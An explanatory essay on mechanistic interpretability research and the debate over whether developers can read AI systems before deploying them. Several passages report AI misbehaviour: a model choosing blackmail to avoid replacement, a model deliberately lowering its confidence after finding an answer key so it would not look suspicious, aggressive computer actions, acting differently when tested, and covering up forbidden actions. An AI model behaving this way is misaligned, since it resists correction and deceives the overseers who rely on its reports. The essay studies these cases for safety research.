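A much blunter method has since produced more readable networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 survived. In Filan's experiments, by contrast, pruning came at the end and left one weight in ten.

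The team at OpenAI wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with every other neuron frozen at its average value. These parts, called circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models of equal overall ability. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the model made the model much worse at the task.

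The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. In pseudocode, it does roughly this:

```
close_string(text):
    find the earlier token where quote_detector is active
    kind = quote_type at that token   # positive: double, negative: single
    return the quotation mark that matches kind
```

Another circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. When they tested this, the complete model did make these mistakes, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure from the description of a circuit is strong evidence that the description is correct, and is close to what Filan wanted developers to be able to do.

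The number of nonzero weights is a very simple quantity, so these results support Filan's reply to Dai. They also support Dai's warning about performance. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Making a sparse model larger improves the trade-off between ability and readability, but the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists this as a challenge.

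Even the small circuits are less isolated than they look. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit would probably be hard to find without already knowing the task. In a comment on leogao's forum post announcing the work (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like a system's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues accept that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, because their method describes everything at the level of individual neurons and weights. Filan's higher-level primitives are meant to avoid this problem, but sparse training does not supply them.

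*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, reproduced the main results but also presented evidence that the circuits don't match the models' computations. Gao and colleagues had themselves called freezing neurons at their averages an imperfect test of faithfulness.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without choosing tasks in advance. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a speech verb", then deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to restore at least 75% of the lost performance, and the opposite rule no more than 25%. On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao's model reliably passed, as did 9.6% in a second sparse model.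 In two ordinary models the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short rule, and a rule for when a weight matters only partly explains what it does.

Researchers are also trying to reduce the drawbacks of sparsity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of neurons that can be active at once, rather than the number of weights, and finds that making the network moderately wider can offset the loss in performance. Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. If this method can be made to work well,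 developers could study the sparse model and deploy the more efficient ordinary one, though they would depend on the translation being faithful.

### Splitting up a finished network

Dai's most pessimistic prediction was about networks that nobody had trained to be readable. Some evidence suggests that these are less tangled than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that descriptions based on a language model's ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those based on features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to re-express a model's activations in more readable units.

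Parameter decomposition goes further and divides the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one pattern, v, in the incoming activations and adds another, u, to the output. There are infinitely many ways to split any matrix like this, so the method searches for a split in which each input needs only a few of the pieces. This resembles searching for clusters, except that each piece can involve many neurons and share them with many other pieces.

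Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, train a second network to predict how important each piece of the first is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. They multiply each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and require the output to stay the same. A penalty keeps the predictions low, so a piece gets a high value only if the output depends on it. An earlier version of the method was impractical because each piece took up as much memory as the whole network. The new version recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks, including some on which the earlier version had failed.

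A year later, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied an improved version to a language model with 67 million weights. This produced about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 mattering at any one position in a text. Many had roles that people could recognise. This is encouraging, because no one had trained the model to be readable and the number of pieces is not hopelessly large.

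The pieces reproduce the model less well than one would expect from those numbers. With all of them switched on, performance was close to the original's. With only the important ones on, the model did about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The improved method also searches for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces. A brief search found removals that changed the output moderately, but a longer one found removals that severely degraded it.

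A decomposition could match the model on every input by using a separate piece for each one, but this wouldn't explain how the model works. If unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination without changing the output, explanations of single inputs can be joined into an explanation of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know how well the output must withstand these removals, since a clever search can also exploit harmless noise.

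The method also takes a lot of computation. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has roughly 500 million weights, several times as many as the model under study. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by looking only for pieces that the model uses on a chosen set of inputs. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tries to make the method scale by tying each piece more closely to the information it reads and writes. Either might make the method practical for larger models, but a model of 67 million weights is tiny compared with the systems Dai had in mind.

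A list of pieces is also not a program, because it leaves out how the pieces interact. Dai worried about interactions as much as about the number of modules, and the 2026 study has only begun to examine how its pieces combine inside the neurons. The study's method looks for a short description of the weights in use, much as Filan's remarks on compression would suggest. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that this is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a computation is.

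## What developers would do with it and what it would cost

Filan intended the pseudocode for an AI system's developers, who could read it, find properties they thought undesirable and correct them before deploying the system. He imagined them checking whether the system conformed to some theory of aligned AI, or looking for a "deceive the human" subroutine. The usual alternative is to run the system in a test environment and watch what it does. Developers then have to make sure that nothing it does there can affect the outside world, which Filan expected to be laborious.

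Another weakness of tests is that a system may behave differently when it recognises one. Anthropic used a probe for the idea of being in a test on its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs of that idea 8 to 17% of the time. When researchers suppressed the signal, the model followed harmful instructions somewhat more often, but its tendency to deceive changed little.

### A filter before deployment

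Filan gave a longer version of the safety argument in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020). He had no favourite design for aligned AI. He expected somebody else to come up with one and try to build it, after which developers would use transparency to check whether it had worked. He assumed they would hold back any system that failed this check, since a catastrophe would hurt them too. He mainly wanted them to be able to tell whether a system had the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try.

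He doubted that good behaviour in training could settle this, because training relies on simulated situations and the real world is hard to simulate. For example, people may change their behaviour to exploit a system once it is in use. Some things can't appear in training at all, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored as of 2020. A system that behaved well until it saw those factors would pass every test its developers could devise.

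Filan therefore wanted the answer before a system could do any damage. Rohin Shah, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, asked whether computing a network's outputs to interpret them would count as running it. Filan said it would if the outputs could reach anything that could cause a catastrophe, such as the internet or a screen someone was watching.

Developers could instead start with weak systems, scale them up slowly and fix problems as they appear. Filan disagreed with this approach because at some point people use a system of a given power for the first time, and the problems may grow suddenly then. Shah seems more hopeful about gradual progress. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, Shah said he expected people to see problems coming and described interpretability as a challenge that researchers can work on repeatedly now. He still saw some risk when AI systems become powerful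 enough to take over.

Readable pseudocode is of limited use to developers who don't know what to look for. Filan wanted a theory of agents to help identify dangerous structures, including anything that works like a belief or a preference. The theory's definitions had to refer to facts that developers can easily establish before running the system. He rejected defining an agent as anything people can best predict by assuming it pursues a goal, because that definition depends on the observer and on watching the system act.

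Filan thought better definitions could sometimes replace such definitions, and gave temperature as an example. Physicists define it as ∂E/∂S, the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy at fixed volume and particle number. Filan treated this as a definition that depends on an observer's beliefs, but for almost all systems a thermometer gives the same number as the definition. He admitted that nobody had found the equivalent of a thermometer for "belief" or "optimisation". This is a serious gap in the plan, because a harmful routine is unlikely to have a name that reveals what it does.

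Filan also argued that the methods for interpreting a system should rest on algorithms that people already trust. No machine learning system should carry out these methods unless developers have first made it transparent and verified it.

A commenter questioned whether reading an algorithm is the best way to find its mistakes. In their example, a human chess player explains moving the queen as an attempt to be more aggressive, while a program's explanation is that it analysed 918,912 moves and chose the one with the smallest possible loss. Filan agreed that the human's explanation reveals more about mistakes in chess. He thought the program's explanation was better for finding mistakes in the program's reasoning, such as looking only one move ahead, and less likely to be made up. The commenter expected deception to come mostly from unusual inputs, in which case explaining the system's response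 to each suspicious input might be enough.

### Parts that resist decomposition

Filan accepted in 2018 that some primitives might never break down into readable steps. He couldn't easily describe how he recognised a laptop by sight, but if he could take "there's a laptop there" as given, describing how he played Tetris or even Go seemed much easier. He expected the pseudocode for a Tetris-playing network to contain steps such as "locate T tetromino" (the T-shaped piece), and people would have to study those steps through visualisation.

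An opaque step is more worrying when it affects a system's motivation. Filan claimed that people often evade oversight because it irritates them, not because they are scheming, and that this irritation reliably steers them away from oversight when it would go badly for them. An AI system might have a similar part, too complicated to decompose, that affects its behaviour without any explicit plan to deceive.

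Filan answered that the rest of the pseudocode would still show where this part is and how the network uses it, so developers would know what to test. He also suggested that people may be unable to examine their irritation because being unaware of it is useful to them, rather than because it's complicated. If so, the machine version might be easier to understand. But training can also favour motives that are hard to detect. For example, if developers penalise a network whenever a probe finds some concept, the network may learn to store the concept elsewhere.

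Anthropic's experiments with emotions give the main answer some support. In one test scenario, Claude was about to be replaced and found emails showing that the employee responsible was having an affair. A signal associated with desperation rose as the deadline approached, and the model then chose blackmail. Strengthening that signal made blackmail more likely, while strengthening a signal for calm made the model more likely to accept being replaced. The researchers could run this test without turning "desperation" into pseudocode, but they had to think of looking for it first.

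Finding a part without knowing its role can also mislead developers. When Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions on a computer, Anthropic found that signals for security risks and unsafe code were active inside the model. Blocking them made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise actions it should avoid.

### The estimate of 50,000 to one

Shah agreed that more people should analyse neural networks, but he doubted that developers would ever keep a dangerous system back because they had understood its mechanism. He thought the cost would be far too high. At first he guessed that a mechanistically understood system would cost 100 times as much as an ordinary one. Filan agreed that this was probably too expensive but suspected that the guess was too high. Shah said he had pulled the number out of nowhere, and that an estimate based on existing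 work would be much worse:

```
cost of training an image classifier:     $50
cost of understanding it:                 10 person-years × $250,000 = $2,500,000
ratio:                                    $2,500,000 / $50 = 50,000
after corrections:                        50,000 / (2 × 2 × 10) = 1,250
```

The corrections cover costs that the $50 leaves out. Shah allowed a factor of at most 2 for the researchers' time in training the classifier and another 2 for trying different training settings. He was less sure about the cost of collecting data and suggested a factor of 10. The $50 came from a highly optimised training run, but he did not adjust for this because he expected developers of expensive systems to optimise theirs too.

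All these figures are rough. The ten person-years had not produced a complete explanation, but they included the time spent working out how to do such research. Filan pointed out that researchers had learned a lot about what to look for, so the next network should take less work to explain.

What matters more is how the ratio changes as networks grow. Shah thought the cost of understanding would grow in proportion to the size of the network if it was nicely modular, and probably faster if it wasn't. Filan replied that training costs also grow faster than size. He cited research on language models in which the loss falls as C^(−0.05) when only the training cost C is limited, and as N^(−0.08) when only the number of weights N is. Setting the two equal gives

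C ∝ N^(0.08/0.05) = N^1.6.

By this formula, a network with 1,000 times as many weights costs about 63,000 times as much to train. If understanding it costs only 1,000 times as much, Shah's corrected ratio falls from 1,250 to about 20. But if the cost of understanding grows with the square of the number of weights, the ratio rises to about 20,000. Filan warned that equating the two formulas might not be valid. Shah thought training costs could plausibly grow faster than the cost of understanding, but doubted that they would.

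Later work hasn't settled which exponent is right. Weight-sparse training makes networks easier to read, but it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, which is at or above the level Filan thought was too much.

### Laptops, leaky abstractions and superhuman concepts

Shah also compared networks to laptops. He had trained in computer science but didn't think he understood how a laptop works at a mechanistic level, even though engineers design laptops to be understandable and there are good learning materials. Neural networks have neither advantage. Filan replied that only a system's developers had to understand it, and that laptop makers probably met this standard.

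Shah said he would be shocked if anyone understood how a laptop loads a website down to the individual gates, the tiny circuits that perform its logic. Filan had meant to ask for less. He wanted developers to have a nearly complete understanding of the intermediate parts and how they combine, but different people could understand different parts. Shah dropped the website example because he decided it was confusing. He meant something closer to giving a laptop to 19th-century scientists, although he thought this overstated the difficulty.

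Another participant objected that engineers had developed laptops over many years and understood each part along the way. Shah accepted that developers might build an AI system like this, by combining small modules they understood into larger ones, but he thought they would fall behind competitors who trained whole systems at once. He thought developers who did train a whole system at once, even with a penalty that encouraged modularity, would be in the position of the scientists with the laptop. One compromise raised in the discussion was to train a moderately capable system as a whole, work out what its modules do, and use those modules in training a more capable one.

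Shah also worried that abstractions leak, meaning that a simplified account of a part leaves out details that sometimes matter. For example, programmers presumably understand their own code but still write bugs. Filan suggested training each module to fit the developers' description of it more closely. He hoped that if developers retrained the modules separately, the remaining errors would be unrelated and would make the system perform worse rather than fail catastrophically. Shah pointed out that if the description ran fast enough, developers could use it in place of the module. He guessed that neither approach would work well, since the reason abstractions leak is probably that no good leak-free ones exist.

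Superhuman systems may also use concepts that no person has. Filan saw no way to avoid this, though he thought people who learned such concepts could use them to understand other systems. Shah expected this problem to arise sooner in subjects such as protein folding, where people have no intuition, than in image recognition. Filan hoped that specialists who understood a system's inputs could work out the first modules, then use those to understand the next ones. He also thought planning was more likely than image recognition to involve crisp mathematical algorithms. If he was right, image classifiers might have been unusually hard systems to start with.

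Shah still saw several uses for the research. A small model that had learned to deceive would be a much more convincing warning if researchers could show the mechanism, because sceptics couldn't dismiss the behaviour as an odd bug. Safety tests could check whether training in a particular environment had produced some prohibited kind of reasoning. A law might forbid very large systems that weren't mechanistically transparent. Filan accepted the first two uses but thought the law would attract little support if transparency barely worked or was very expensive. More broadly, Shah advised finding a way to train systems that avoids deception, so that nobody has to judge an arbitrary network after training.

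### The dispute over full understanding

By 2025 the leading companies had much more experience of trying to interpret networks, and they disagreed about what it meant. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that developers should eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He described an exercise in which one Anthropic team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The scan Amodei wanted is close to Filan's filter, although a scan can find a problem without fully describing the network.

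Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compared neural networks to brains and the weather, whose behaviour people can't usefully explain one small part at a time. They argued that a model that takes up terabytes may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to study patterns across the whole network and use them to control its behaviour. Their argument resembles Wei Dai's from 2018, but they could also point to years of disappointing results.

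One such result came from Google DeepMind, which reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025 after simple probes did better at detecting harmful requests. In December, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others on its interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. They now planned to choose problems that mattered directly for making advanced AI go well and to measure progress by experiment. Nanda, who had led the study of the network that adds on a circle, had become more cautious. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that he still found the research very useful, though in a different way than he had expected.

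Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into readable components and describing how these interact, which is close to what Filan proposed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has turned mostly to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

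One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how it solves problems. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to know why. Much of this work examines a model while it runs or after something has gone wrong, but Filan wanted developers to find problems beforehand.

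These changes are good evidence that full understanding won't arrive soon enough for the companies' immediate needs, but weaker evidence that it's impossible. Some researchers are still pursuing it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, is looking for mechanistic explanations of networks' behaviour that would help detect and correct misalignment. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls this "an ambitious bet" and is excited about its chances.

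*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a procedure that would estimate from a network's weights how often the network will fail catastrophically, even if nobody has ever seen it fail. Developers would then train the network to lower the estimate. This would meet Filan's demand for a warning in advance, and would also address Christiano's old worry about failures too rare to find by searching. But developers would get a probability and might still be unable to read the network's algorithm.

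Nick Cammarata, who worked on the Circuits articles at OpenAI and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, holds a view closer to Filan's original hope. In a 26,000-word blog post published in October 2026, he argued that neural networks may be more readable than researchers had thought. The post drew both praise and scepticism. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest isn't evidence that the idea is right.

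### AI systems that interpret other systems

All of Shah's $2.5 million was for human labour, which AI systems could now partly replace. One method trains a second model to read the first model's activations and describe them in English. Anthropic used such an interpreter when Mythos Preview came across an answer key while exploring its computer. The interpreter described a concern that too much confidence would look suspicious, and Mythos Preview did give the correct answer with low confidence.

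This is the kind of evidence Filan hoped for, but it breaks his rule against unverified interpreters. Nobody can see how the interpreter reaches its conclusions, and some of them may be guesses. Researchers often use a copy of the model under study as the interpreter, which is a poor choice if they suspect that model of hiding something.

Another method has one network turn the activations into text, then checks the text by having a second network recover the activations from it alone. This is a little like Filan's test of faithfulness, because a description that leaves out too much will fail. However, the two networks could conceivably pass by using words in ways a human reader would misunderstand.

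Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study of single weights comes closer to satisfying the rule because the researchers tested the language model's explanations by deleting weights. Developers don't need to trust the source of an explanation if they can trust the test. But most of the weights had no explanation that reliably passed, and the tests covered only the text the researchers tried.

Automation almost certainly reduces the cost of individual explanations. To bring Shah's corrected ratio down to one, it would have to do all ten person-years of work for about $2,000. Nobody can yet say how close it is, because no large modern network has been completely explained, so there is no total cost to compare with the cost of training. Any comparison should also include the cost of verifying the automated interpreter or checking its answers.

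Filan suggested that developers might meet his rule in stages, using systems they had already verified to help examine more powerful ones. The blogger tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (2026), argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones, partly because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If that holds for the most capable systems, each stage could be manageable. Developers would still need a first interpreter they had verified by other means, and the language models that researchers have decomposed in most detail are probably too small to serve as one.
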